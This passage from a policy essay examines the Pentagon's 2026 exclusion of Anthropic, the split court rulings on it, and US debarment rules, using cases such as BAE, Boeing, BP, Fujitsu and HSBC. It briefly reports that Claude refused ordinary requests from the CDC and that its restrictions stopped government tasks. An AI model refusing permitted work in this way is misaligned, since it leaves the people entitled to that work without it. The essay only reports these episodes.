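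The Pentagon originally aimed to stop using Claude by the end of August, according to 정's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026). TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026) reported that the Air Force Research Laboratory had told its contractors to finish removing Anthropic's products by 1 September. It described this as earlier than the Pentagon's own deadline, so the Pentagon may have extended its deadline by then. On 11 September, Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported that the department expected to finish moving its classified work within weeks. The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, according to 정's article, which blamed the delay on the number of systems that contained Claude.

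By that count, the switch took a little over seven months from the president's order and ended about five weeks after the original deadline. The FDA took less than ten weeks to move its Elsa assistant from Claude to Gemini. The Pentagon's switch was harder because it involved many systems, some of them classified and some belonging to Palantir, and took place during a war.

Toh and Mullins wrote on 26 October that it was "far from clear" that the military had stopped relying on Anthropic, and that media reports described it as still struggling to remove Claude from mission-critical systems. The reports they link to for that struggle date from March, when the work had barely begun, so they are weak evidence about October. Toh and Mullins also doubt whether the Pentagon has found an adequate replacement. That doubt is harder to dismiss because the Pentagon, like the FDA, does not appear to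 have published any comparison of Claude with the models that replaced it.

### What the Pentagon wanted from the next supplier

The papers that The Intercept obtained include a version of OpenAI's contract in which the Pentagon asks for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that rarely turns down a request. OpenAI said that this was an early draft and that it had rejected the language. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then told The Intercept hours later to disregard the confirmation. Whether the document was a draft or the signed contract, the Pentagon seems to have wanted a supplier whose model would refuse fewer requests.

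OpenAI also said that its signed agreement bars the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons and for high-stakes automated decisions. If so, the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI that sound very similar to the ones for which it banned Anthropic. OpenAI's wording may leave the military more room. Amodei thought so, and in a leaked memo he called the deal's safety arrangements "safety theater", though he was describing a competitor. Outsiders can't tell who is right while the oversight section is blacked out.

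### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two different laws, which is why two courts have reached opposite results. Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that one designation used section 3252 of title 10, a 2010 law that lets the Secretary keep risky suppliers out of the Pentagon's national security systems. The other used the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which also covers information technology at other agencies. Hickey (2026) explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* that challenges under the 2018 law go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic filed there on 9 March and sued the same day in Northern California over the designation under the 2010 law, the president's order and Hegseth's ban on doing business with it.

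In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled on 27 August that they were unlawful. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The Pentagon's only justification was a four-page memo by Michael, dated three days after Hegseth announced the result. In it, Michael complained that Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" through the press. He also claimed that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, but the government dropped this claim in court after Anthropic produced evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it.

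Lin also pointed to an email about the contract that Michael sent to Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal designation. Michael wrote, "I think we are very close here." An official who really believed that Anthropic might sabotage the military's software would not have been trying to close a deal with it.

The D.C. Circuit was more receptive to the Pentagon from the start. In April it refused to pause the designation, as the government technology news site MeriTalk reported. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military's supply of AI during a war. On 25 September a divided panel upheld the exclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, noted that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from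 doing tasks for government users, and that a dispute had arisen over whether the contract allowed its use in an operation abroad. He concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably doubt that Claude would work when needed. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

The wording of the laws explains part of the split. The 2010 law covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin thought it absurd to call a company an adversary for being stubborn about a contract. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" will manipulate a product to deny or disrupt its use, and that wording is easier to stretch to a supplier that restricts its own model.

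But the courts also disagreed about the same events. Katsas thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, while Lin thought it had acted because Anthropic criticised it in public. Lin described a case in which Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. On the military operation, Lin found only that an Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor about it, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection.

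| | Northern California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 2010 law, for Pentagon national security systems | 2018 law, for government information technology |
| Whose interference counts as a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by 2–1, 25 September |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
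| Notice to Anthropic | Should have come before the ban | Prompt notice afterwards was enough |
| What the ruling leaves in force | No government-wide ban, no boycott by contractors, no designation under the 2010 law | The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work on them |

In practice, Claude is barred from Pentagon work but available almost everywhere else. Civilian agencies can buy it, and defence contractors can use it in work for other customers. The Justice Department had conceded much of this before Lin first ruled. Wiley Connect reports that its lawyers told the court in March that the designation under the 2010 law would not stop contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. They later admitted that Hegseth had no statutory basis for his wider boycott. But by the time Lin blocked the boycott, contractors had begun reviewing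 or ending their use of Claude, and over a hundred of Anthropic's business customers had contacted the company with concerns.

Neither ruling requires the Pentagon to buy Claude. Lin wrote that the department is free to choose its AI supplier, and Anthropic had offered to help it move to another one. Notice & Comment points out that the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement, but instead invoked a rarely used national security law.

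Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the panel gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The technology trade association CCIA warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of where they stand.

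The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse relies on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, but they suggest that the panel's decision may not last. The exclusion remains in force until the court acts.

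### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon argues that elected governments and their officials decide how to use force, and that a supplier shouldn't be able to overrule them. Michael has said that the military's rules cannot be left "in the hands of one private company". Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the president, makes the case more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a company becoming critical to military missions while reserving control over lawful uses, because commanders then cannot be sure what the product will do. As an example, Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits.

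This is a serious concern, because a military should not have to phone a supplier during an attack. It is a good reason not to buy Claude, but a much weaker reason to label Anthropic a security threat, since the Pentagon could have bought something else. Claude's refusals don't justify singling out Anthropic either. The government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier to national security than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

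Anthropic answers that it never sought to run military operations. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. On this view, the two limits are closer to a manufacturer's warning about what its product can't safely do and a refusal to take part in mass surveillance. The Pentagon had also worked under these limits for about two years without complaint. The safety argument is stronger for weapons than for surveillance, because Anthropic knows better than the Pentagon how often Claude makes mistakes but has no special expertise in what surveillance the law should permit.

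Even if Anthropic is right about the limits, they gave it little control. They were only contract terms, and the company could not see how the military was using Claude. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Claude had played a part in a US strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

### Dependence did not prevent the ban

In wartime, the government tried to drop a supplier it relied on, even though doing so caused the government considerable harm. That rules out the strongest form of the dependence argument, in which a state can never act against a company it needs. The existing contracts with three rivals surely made this easier. If Anthropic had been the only company under contract, the Pentagon would have had to start from nothing, and compelling Anthropic to supply Claude might have looked like the better option.

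Dependence still affected how the Pentagon went about dropping Anthropic. The military gave itself six months, used Claude in combat after the ban, and missed its deadline. The government also still wanted Anthropic's best work. In April, Anthropic talked to senior White House officials about Mythos, its new model with strong cybersecurity abilities. Lin's ruling cites news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it. It may be hard to keep excluding a company that releases a model officials badly want.

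Dependence may even have made the Pentagon harsher toward Anthropic. A supplier's rules about autonomous weapons don't affect an office that uses a chatbot to draft emails, but they looked like a veto to a military that was starting to plan strikes with the same model. Politics explains the harshness at least as well, though. The president called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and a government with that opinion of a supplier might have punished it whether or not it depended on the product.

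Anthropic's refusal of contract terms led to the ban. Nobody in the dispute accused the company of injuring the public, and Michael's email suggests that the Pentagon would have kept buying Claude if Anthropic had signed. The case is therefore poor evidence about whether the government would exclude a supplier for consumer harm. The government cited the military's need for AI as a reason both to protect xAI from a lawsuit in the Southaven case and to remove Anthropic as a supplier. In both cases, it was defending its access to AI on terms it liked.

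A consumer-harm case would normally go through the ordinary exclusion rules, whose procedures the Pentagon bypassed here. The incentives would also differ. The Pentagon paid to replace Claude and expected to get models it could use as it wished, while an agency that dropped a supplier over a harmful chatbot would pay mostly for other people's benefit.

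## Why large contractors are rarely excluded from government work

The Pentagon used national security law against Anthropic, but a US agency that stops trusting a supplier normally uses *Subpart 9.4* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for most federal purchasing. These rules let officials exclude a company of any size, and officials have occasionally excluded very large ones. But the rules exist to protect the government as a buyer, and they give agencies several ways to keep buying from an excluded company.

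### Who decides, and on what grounds

Each agency has a suspending and debarring official who decides whether to exclude a company. The clearest ground for debarment is a conviction or civil judgment for an offence such as fraud, bribery or making false statements. The official can also debar a company without a court ruling if most of the evidence shows that it seriously breached a government contract, owes more than $10,000 in overdue federal tax, or knowingly hid certain crimes connected with a contract. A catch-all provision allows debarment for any other cause serious enough to affect the company's "present responsibility", meaning whether the government can trust it now.

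None of the listed grounds for debarment mentions injury to the public. If California won its suit over OpenAI's allegedly deceptive safety claims, the ruling might count as a judgment for false statements. An official who wanted to debar a company only because its chatbot had harmed teenagers would probably need the catch-all ground.

Specialists disagree about whether agencies should exclude contractors for misconduct unrelated to government contracts. Warnock (2012), in *Principled or Practical Responsibility*, describes a dispute between Christopher Yukins, a law professor who suggested limiting the grounds for exclusion to conduct connected with those contracts, and Steven Shaw, an Air Force debarring official who disagreed. After the accounting scandal at the telephone company MCI WorldCom, Senator Susan Collins argued that a contractor should meet ethical standards in its business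 generally. Under Yukins' rule, an agency could rarely exclude a company for harming consumers.

Suspension is the faster of the two procedures. It requires only "adequate evidence" and a need for immediate action, and an indictment counts as adequate evidence. The company has 30 days to respond, but it is already barred from new contracts during that time. If no legal proceedings begin, the suspension ends after 12 months, or after 18 at a prosecutor's request.

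Before debarring a company, the official must send it a notice and hear its reply, with witnesses if the company raises a genuine dispute about the facts. Debarment generally lasts up to three years. The notice alone blocks new contracts, so a company can lose business before a final decision.

Once a ground for exclusion exists, the company has to prove that it is a responsible contractor. The official weighs 17 factors, including whether the company reported the problem itself, disciplined the people involved and added new controls. Another factor is the actual or potential harm from the wrongdoing, so injury to the public can strengthen the case for exclusion even though it isn't a listed ground.

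### The rule against punishment

Under the FAR, officials may exclude companies only to protect the government, "not for purposes of punishment". This follows from the test of present responsibility, which a company may pass if it has replaced its managers and fixed its controls since the offence. Courts could overturn a debarment imposed as punishment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Procurement Debarment and Suspension of Government Contractors* (2015).

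The rule probably favours large companies even when officials apply it fairly. A corporation with 100,000 employees can dismiss the guilty ones, hire a compliance department and show the official an impressive plan, but a self-employed builder who defrauded the government can't remove the guilty person from his business.

An agency can also weaken its case for excluding a company by buying from it. The Congressional Research Service warns that a court could find a debarment arbitrary if the agency already knew the facts when it judged the company responsible enough for a contract. An agency that buys a chatbot soon after a public scandal may therefore find it harder to exclude the company over that scandal later. The Pentagon took this sort of risk in July 2025, when it gave xAI an award shortly after Grok produced antisemitic output.

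Congress has written some punitive exclusions into particular statutes, and agencies usually can't waive them. A criminal conviction under the Clean Air Act bars the facility where the offence took place from federal contracts until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) certifies that the company has corrected the problem. Only the president can waive the bar, by finding that the country's "paramount" interests require it and notifying Congress. The NAACP's suit over xAI's turbines can't trigger this exclusion because it is a civil case. Only the Justice Department could bring a criminal case, and it has spent months trying to end the civil one.

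The current rewrite of the FAR has so far not changed the rule against using exclusion as punishment. In January 2025, before the rewrite began, the government brought the exclusion rules closer to those for grants and loans through *Federal Acquisition Regulation Improving Consistency Between Procurement and Nonprocurement* (2025), published in the Federal Register. Later that year it began the rewrite, which it calls the "Revolutionary FAR Overhaul", and issued interim texts that nearly all agencies have adopted. *FAR Part 9 Crosswalk*, a comparison of the old and interim wording by the law firm Crowell & Moring, shows that the policy on exclusion stayed the same apart from changes such as "must" for "shall".

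The formal rewrite of this part of the FAR is unfinished. The government published its proposed rule on 18 September 2026 and took comments until 19 October. It gave no date for a final rule, according to *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). The official codified text is still the version of *Subpart 9.4* that took effect on 13 March 2026.

### What an excluded company can still sell

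An exclusion applies across the executive branch, except at agencies whose heads waive it in writing. A waiver requires a "compelling reason," which the FAR doesn't define.

| What an agency wants to do | Position while the company is excluded |
|---|---|
| Sign a new contract | Needs a waiver |
| Extend a contract, use an option or add new work | Needs a waiver |
| Place a new order under a government-wide supply schedule | Needs a waiver |
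| Keep using an existing contract | Allowed, unless the agency head decides otherwise |
| Buy another company's product that contains the excluded company's model | Often allowed, if the model counts as an off-the-shelf item |
| Sign an "other transaction" agreement | Outside these rules |

Because existing contracts can continue, an agency can exclude a company without turning off any software. This may help less with AI that agencies buy by usage. An agency with a three-year licence could keep using the software, but one that places frequent small orders with no guaranteed minimum could soon need a waiver.

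A contractor generally can't give an excluded company a subcontract worth more than $45,000, but the limit does not apply to commercial off-the-shelf items. This exception could matter more for AI than for most products. Agencies already get Claude inside other suppliers' products, and if a standard commercial model counts as off-the-shelf, an excluded AI company could lose its direct contracts and still reach the same agencies that way.

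"Other transaction" agreements are flexible contracts, often for prototypes, that fall outside ordinary procurement law. In 2025 the government declined to extend the exclusion rules to them, as the law firm Wiley noted in *FAR Council Issues Long-Awaited Final Rule*. The Pentagon used one that year for OpenAI's $200 million award. The Pentagon could refuse to sign such an agreement with an excluded company, but the exclusion rules don't require it to.

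An official can also settle a case with an administrative agreement, which keeps the company eligible while it reforms under supervision. The company might have to pay for an independent monitor, train its staff and report regularly to the agency. The official could in principle ask an AI supplier for outside safety tests of its consumer chatbot. The supplier would have little reason to agree unless it believed the agency might otherwise exclude it.

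### BAE and Boeing's rocket business

BAE Systems, a British defence company, pleaded guilty in the United States in March 2010 to a conspiracy that included making false statements about its anti-corruption programme, and paid a $400 million fine. The case arose from suspected bribery in foreign arms sales, but prosecutors did not charge BAE with bribery. They noted in their sentencing memorandum that the charge they chose was unlikely to trigger mandatory exclusion in the European Union.

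The United States did not debar BAE either, and awarded the company over $6 billion in contracts the following year. A 10% profit on that work would have been $600 million, well above the fine.

The misconduct involved the British parent, while an American subsidiary with its own management did much of the US work. The FAR lets an official exclude an affiliate only by naming it and giving it a chance to respond, so an official could have defended excluding only the parent. But the government imposed no procurement exclusion, even though a guilty plea to lying about compliance is quite a strong reason to doubt a company's present responsibility.

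On 24 July 2003 the Air Force suspended three Boeing units after finding that the company had thousands of pages of documents belonging to its rival Lockheed Martin. It also moved seven rocket launches, worth about $1 billion, from Boeing to Lockheed. Scott Amey wrote in *Suspension and debarment* that the government then gave Boeing three waivers, which let it win three launch contracts worth over $100 million before the suspension ended in March 2005.

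Amey works for the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that has long criticised the exclusion system, but he also reports the government's side. Officials told POGO privately that two of the waivers avoided repeating work, which would have cost taxpayers money and taken years. Waivers are meant for such cases, and the officials were also describing the cost of switching suppliers. Some insiders told POGO that mergers in the defence industry had left the government with too few alternatives.

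The launch market became even more concentrated in 2006, when Boeing and Lockheed merged their launch businesses into a joint venture. The venture had the market for large military launches almost to itself until the Air Force certified SpaceX in 2015.

SpaceX now owns xAI, so the government's dependence on SpaceX's rockets could also protect its chatbot, Grok. A debarment covers every division of a company unless the official limits it. An official who wanted to act over Grok could exclude only the business that makes it, as the Air Force excluded only three Boeing units. But SpaceX would know that a wider exclusion was unlikely, because it would put rocket launches at risk.

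### BP's suspension after Deepwater Horizon

BP is the best example of an agency excluding a supplier the government needed. The explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig in April 2010 killed 11 workers and caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. In November 2012 BP agreed to plead guilty to 14 criminal counts and pay $4 billion. On 28 November, less than two weeks later, the EPA suspended BP and many of its affiliates from new federal contracts, citing a "lack of business integrity". BP was one of the US military's largest fuel suppliers at the time.

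BP's exclusion lasted more than 15 months. When the court accepted the plea in January 2013, the Clean Water Act conviction also brought a mandatory bar on the BP unit responsible, at its Houston headquarters. BP sued the EPA that August, and the British government supported BP in court. In March 2014 the EPA lifted the exclusion in return for a five-year administrative agreement, under which BP accepted independent auditing and outside checks on its safety and ethics.

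BP's fuel sales to the military seem to have protected it before the spill, however. The EPA had been considering a wider debarment over BP's earlier offences, which included a pipeline leak in Alaska. Jeanne Pascal, the EPA lawyer on that case, told ProPublica in 2010 that, according to the Pentagon, BP was supplying about 80% of the fuel for US forces in the Middle East. She expected that if the EPA debarred BP, the military would get an exception and the agency would have less leverage, so she tried to negotiate a settlement. Her account is unusually direct in describing an official who held back because another part of the government needed the supplier.

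Several things had changed by November 2012. Deepwater Horizon was a far worse disaster, BP had agreed to plead guilty to manslaughter, and US troops had left Iraq. The military could also replace BP's fuel more easily than a rocket or an AI model built into classified software, because other companies sold similar fuel. Existing contracts could continue, so the suspension did not threaten an immediate loss of fuel.

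The EPA, which did not need BP's aviation fuel, made the decision to exclude the company. The Congressional Research Service explains that any agency may exclude a company, even one it has no contract with, although the agency whose contract is at issue usually acts. The BP case suggests that an agency may find it easier to exclude a supplier when it has little need for the product.

The suspension also came more than two and a half years after the explosion. The EPA did not have to wait for a guilty plea, because a suspension requires only adequate evidence. BP therefore remained free to win federal contracts while public anger was at its worst.

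### Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down contributed to both. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by deceiving the aircraft safety regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, about that software. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors would drop the charge after three years if Boeing made the agreed payments and reforms.

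Boeing agreed to pay over $2.5 billion. Of that, $1.77 billion was compensation for its airline customers, and $500 million went to a fund for the families of those who died. The criminal penalty was $243.6 million, less than a tenth of the total.

The agreement gave defence officials a possible ground for excluding Boeing. Under the FAR, a deferred prosecution can count as a conviction for debarment, and a formal criminal charge counts as an indictment, which can support a suspension. No agency excluded Boeing. An official could reasonably have concluded that deceiving an aviation regulator was weak evidence about Boeing's defence division, but a company that misleads one part of the government about safety might also mislead another.

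In January 2024, two days before the agreement was due to expire, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The Justice Department decided that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to build a proper compliance programme. That July, Boeing agreed to plead guilty, pay another $243.6 million fine and accept an independent monitor for three years.

Since 2012, spending laws have generally barred agencies from contracting with a recently convicted corporation unless an agency has considered excluding it and found that unnecessary, according to Sacilotto's *A Long Overdue Update Suspension and Debarment Under the FAR Today*. A guilty plea by Boeing would therefore have forced the government to decide whether to exclude its largest aircraft supplier. The Pentagon said it would assess Boeing's plans for reform before deciding.

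The government never had to decide whether to exclude Boeing after a guilty plea, because the plea deal fell through. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected it in December 2024, objecting to how the government would choose the company's monitor and to the court's small role in supervising the company. In May 2025 the Justice Department agreed to drop the prosecution in return for over $1.1 billion, made up of a fine, more money for the crash victims' families and spending on Boeing's own safety and compliance. O'Connor dismissed the case on 6 November 2025. He doubted that the deal would give the public enough accountability, but concluded that he had no power to keep the prosecution going. Relatives of the victims asked an appeals court to intervene.

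The public record does not show that defence work caused this outcome. Prosecutors defended the 2025 deal by citing the risk of losing at trial and the value of getting money and reforms immediately. The risk was real, since a jury in 2022 had acquitted Mark Forkner, the former Boeing pilot whom prosecutors had accused of deceiving the regulator. The judge's objections to the plea did not concern the military either. No Pentagon official appears to have filed anything like the Pentagon's declaration about Grok in the Southaven case.

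Some circumstantial evidence points the other way. In March 2025, while the charge against Boeing was still pending, the Air Force chose the company to build its next fighter, the F-47, in a deal worth over $20 billion. Two months later the Justice Department dropped its demand for a guilty plea, which spared the Pentagon an awkward decision about whether to exclude Boeing. But the new administration that took office in January was also more lenient towards corporate defendants in general. Dependence, politics and a weak case could explain these events about equally well.

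The military made Boeing an even more important supplier even though the company was being prosecuted over hundreds of deaths. If an AI company faced a similar prosecution, officials could keep signing contracts with it while the case was pending, and each contract would make a conviction more inconvenient.

### Fujitsu and the British Post Office

Fujitsu, the Japanese technology company, resembles an AI supplier more closely because it sold ordinary software to a civilian public body. Its Horizon accounting system reported false shortfalls in British post office branches. Between 1999 and 2015, prosecutors relied on Horizon's figures to convict more than 900 people who ran or worked in those branches, and others lost their savings or homes. The High Court ruled in December 2019 that Horizon had contained serious bugs and errors.

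The British government kept using Fujitsu after the High Court's ruling. A parliamentary committee found in 2024 that the tax authority and other bodies linked to the Treasury had since given the company contracts worth about £1.4 billion. The Post Office still needed Horizon because its replacement was years late, so it extended the contract to March 2025 for £36 million, and later extended it again.

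In January 2024, after a television drama provoked national outrage over the Post Office Horizon scandal, Fujitsu promised to stop bidding for new government contracts while a public inquiry continued. Fujitsu set the terms itself, and they still allowed it to bid where it had an existing government customer or where officials agreed that they needed its skills. These exceptions covered most situations in which an agency depended on Fujitsu. In 2025 Northern Ireland's finance department awarded it a land registry contract worth about £125 million, in a procurement that had started before the pause.

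Fujitsu has been even slower to contribute to redress. Paul Patterson, the head of its European business, told members of Parliament in January 2024 that it had a "moral obligation" to contribute, but the company wanted to wait for the inquiry's findings. By January 2026 it had not named a sum, and taxpayers had paid more than £1 billion in compensation.

Weak law explains part of this. Until February 2025 Britain had no central list of debarred suppliers, and each public body decided for itself whether to reject a bidder. Fujitsu also had not been convicted of a crime, and the Post Office, which had brought many of the prosecutions, shared the blame. But dependence is the obvious reason for the Horizon extensions. Ministers were angry with Fujitsu, but the Post Office could not open its branches without the system.

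An AI supplier could fairly easily follow Fujitsu's example by announcing a pause in bidding while its existing contracts were extended, and postponing any payment until a long inquiry had finished. The US rules offer a firmer option called a voluntary exclusion. This is a written settlement that applies across the government, and the agency must post it on the public exclusion list within three working days.

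### Too big to debar?

Some legal scholars call this problem "too big to debar". They argue that a large contractor can treat the risk of a fine as a cost of doing business, knowing that the government may never detect the offence. Losing access to government contracts would hurt the contractor much more, but officials avoid debarment because they would have to answer for fewer bidders, worse prices and possibly job losses, and would lose a favourite supplier.

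A hypothetical company illustrates the size of the effect. It can earn $200 million by paying a bribe, has a one-in-four chance of getting caught, and earns $600 million a year from government work.

| If the company is caught | Total loss | Expected loss at one in four | Does the bribe pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400m fine only | $400m | $100m | Yes |
| Fine and two years without government work | $1.6bn | $400m | No |
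| Fine and two years' exclusion, with waivers for three-quarters of the work | $700m | $175m | Yes |

The last row is the most worrying because the bribe is still profitable even after the agency has formally excluded the company. Each waiver may be sensible for the agency that needs the product that year, but if companies expect enough waivers, the threat of exclusion will stop deterring bribery.

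POGO's figures, though old, support the claim that large firms escape exclusion. Amey reports that the ten largest federal contractors had 280 instances of actual or alleged misconduct between 1990 and 2003, and paid over $2.97 billion in fines, settlements and other costs. POGO asked 12 agencies for records about their top contractors, and only one said it had ever considered excluding the contractor it was asked about. Around the time Boeing's suspension ended, the government's list of about 43,000 exclusions included no large contractors.

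That count is weaker evidence than it seems, because a list on one date misses short suspensions, including the one Boeing had just completed, and because small companies vastly outnumber large ones. According to *FAR Council Issues Long-Awaited Final Rule*, small businesses made up 61% of exclusions in fiscal years 2021 to 2023, down from 75% in 2017 to 2019. Both percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how many firms of each size broke the rules. The failure of one agency after another even to consider exclusion is stronger evidence of a problem.

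Amey's most telling example is MCI, which supplied the government's long-distance telephone service. The General Services Administration lifted MCI's suspension on 7 January 2004, while federal investigations were still under way. A contract was due to expire three days later, and lifting the suspension allowed the government to extend it. MCI had changed its management since the fraud, so it may well have met the test of present responsibility, but the timing suggests that the government's need for telephone service influenced the decision.

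A guide on JD Supra, a site where law firms publish advice, warns contractors not to assume they are too critical to exclude. An official can exclude an essential supplier because existing contracts continue and agency heads can waive the exclusion for anything they can't do without. The guide adds that a settlement with prosecutors doesn't bind the debarring official, and that agencies sign few administrative agreements compared with the number of exclusions.

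Shaw, the Air Force official, said more bluntly that "no contractor is so big or so important that it can't be debarred". Past cases partly support him. The EPA suspended IBM across the whole government in 2008 over its conduct in bidding for an EPA contract, although it lifted the suspension after about a week. Boeing lost launches worth far more than the work it regained through waivers. BP had to agree to five years of outside supervision before it could compete for contracts again.

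The lawyers' reply shows that a large company can be excluded, but their argument about waivers also explains why large companies may not fear exclusion. Pascal drew the same lesson from BP's fuel contracts. Lawyers also have a reason to tell clients that the danger is real, just as POGO has a reason to find the system broken.

There is also little evidence here on whether companies that reform under threat stay reformed. Boeing promised to improve its ethics after the 2003 scandal, but deceived a regulator about the 737 MAX a little over a decade later, though a different division was responsible. An official deciding whether to accept a company's promises usually can't wait ten years to see whether it keeps them.

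Warnock, an Air Force lawyer, accepts that large contractors get short exclusions and frequent waivers while small ones can lose years of work for minor offences. But he argues that the government cannot insist on model corporate citizens because it relies so heavily on a few companies, and that it should openly adopt a practical policy based on risk. Such a policy is reasonable for buying fighter jets, but it is much less help to people injured by a supplier's consumer product, because officials mainly assess the risk to the government.

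If an AI company's chatbot harmed the public, the practical difficulty in excluding the company would be finding an official willing to start the process, since the agencies using its software would probably have no complaint of their own. An agency that didn't use the product could act, as the EPA did against BP, but government-wide discounts have left fewer such agencies.

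## How prosecutors treated banks thought too important to convict

Officials seldom write down that they spared a company because too much depended on it. The HSBC case is an exception. Congressional staff later obtained emails that officials exchanged in 2012 while the government was deciding whether to seek a conviction. Punishing a company can harm others, and the emails are unusually good evidence of how these collateral consequences can change a prosecution. Later bank cases are more encouraging, since regulators found ways to punish important banks without closing them.

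### What a conviction can cost a bank

A conviction, unlike a fine, can take away the permissions a bank needs to operate. After some convictions, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, has to decide whether to hold a hearing on revoking the bank's charter, or licence. Securities law automatically bars convicted companies from activities such as advising investment funds, although the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can grant waivers, as Reuters' *SEC official dissented on BNP Paribas waiver* (2014) explained. A convicted bank's asset managers can also lose a status that makes it much easier to manage pension money. They lose it for ten years unless the Labor Department grants an exemption.

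Some customers also leave. After Credit Suisse pleaded guilty in 2014, the pension system for Texas state employees suspended trading with it because of a policy against hiring felons, according to Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Needs U.S. Nod on Pension Business Post Conviction*.

An agency can prevent most of these losses, but prosecutors do not control the agencies. They ask regulators what would happen after a conviction, and regulators may warn that the damage could spread to other banks. This warning is most alarming when the bank is systemically important, meaning its failure could damage the wider financial system. Prosecutors then settle for a deferred prosecution agreement, the kind of deal Boeing made in 2021.

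### The lesson of Arthur Andersen

Prosecutors' fear of destroying a company goes back to Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms. In June 2002 a Houston jury convicted it of obstructing justice by destroying documents about its client Enron, the energy company that had collapsed in an accounting scandal. The fine was only $500,000, but Andersen agreed to stop auditing public companies by the end of August, which in effect closed it. About 28,000 people in the United States lost their jobs, according to Ainslie's *Indicting corporations revisited*. Baker's *Prosecuting in the Shadows* (2019) puts the loss at some 85,000, presumably counting Andersen's offices worldwide. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

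Baker cites the law professor Brandon Garrett's argument that the criticism that followed helped push the Justice Department towards deferred prosecution, which it had barely used before 2001. Defence lawyers encouraged the shift by repeating the Andersen story as proof that the government should rarely charge a company with a crime, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability*.

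In *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, Markoff (2012) identified 51 publicly traded companies convicted between 2001 and 2010 and checked what had happened to them. According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, 36 were still in business under the same name and on the same stock exchange, and 11 had merged with or sold themselves to another company on favourable terms. The other four had failed, but Markoff did not think a conviction had caused any of the failures.

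This is good evidence that an ordinary company can survive a conviction, but weaker evidence about giant banks. Prosecutors chose which companies to convict, and they may have spared the ones most likely to collapse. The sample also can't have included many banks, because Garrett's *The Rise of Bank Prosecutions* (2016) found only four bank convictions from 2001 to 2012, none of a bank as large as HSBC.

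Markoff also recommends an exception that would keep deferred prosecution for companies whose core business a conviction would threaten. Andersen fits this exception, since few companies want a convicted auditor to vouch for their accounts. Ainslie adds that the firm was already in trouble over other clients before the Enron scandal. A bank might also fit the exception, but only if a conviction led its regulators to take away its licence.

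### HSBC and the warning from London

HSBC's misconduct was serious and well documented. From 2006 to 2010 its American bank had far too few staff checking for money laundering, and for most of that time it gave Mexico its lowest risk rating, even though drug cartels favoured HSBC's Mexican affiliate. The American bank failed to monitor over $670 billion in wire transfers from that affiliate, and traffickers laundered at least $881 million through it. Other parts of HSBC had spent about a decade disguising payments for customers in Iran, Cuba, Sudan and other countries under US sanctions, and some payment messages included notes such as "do not mention Iran".

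On 11 December 2012, HSBC admitted the facts and signed a five-year deferred prosecution agreement. It forfeited $1.256 billion and paid $665 million in civil penalties, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *HSBC to Pay $1.9 Billion, Gets Monitor and Prosecution Deferred*. One analyst estimated that the total equalled about five weeks of the bank's income. Prosecutors charged no HSBC employee.

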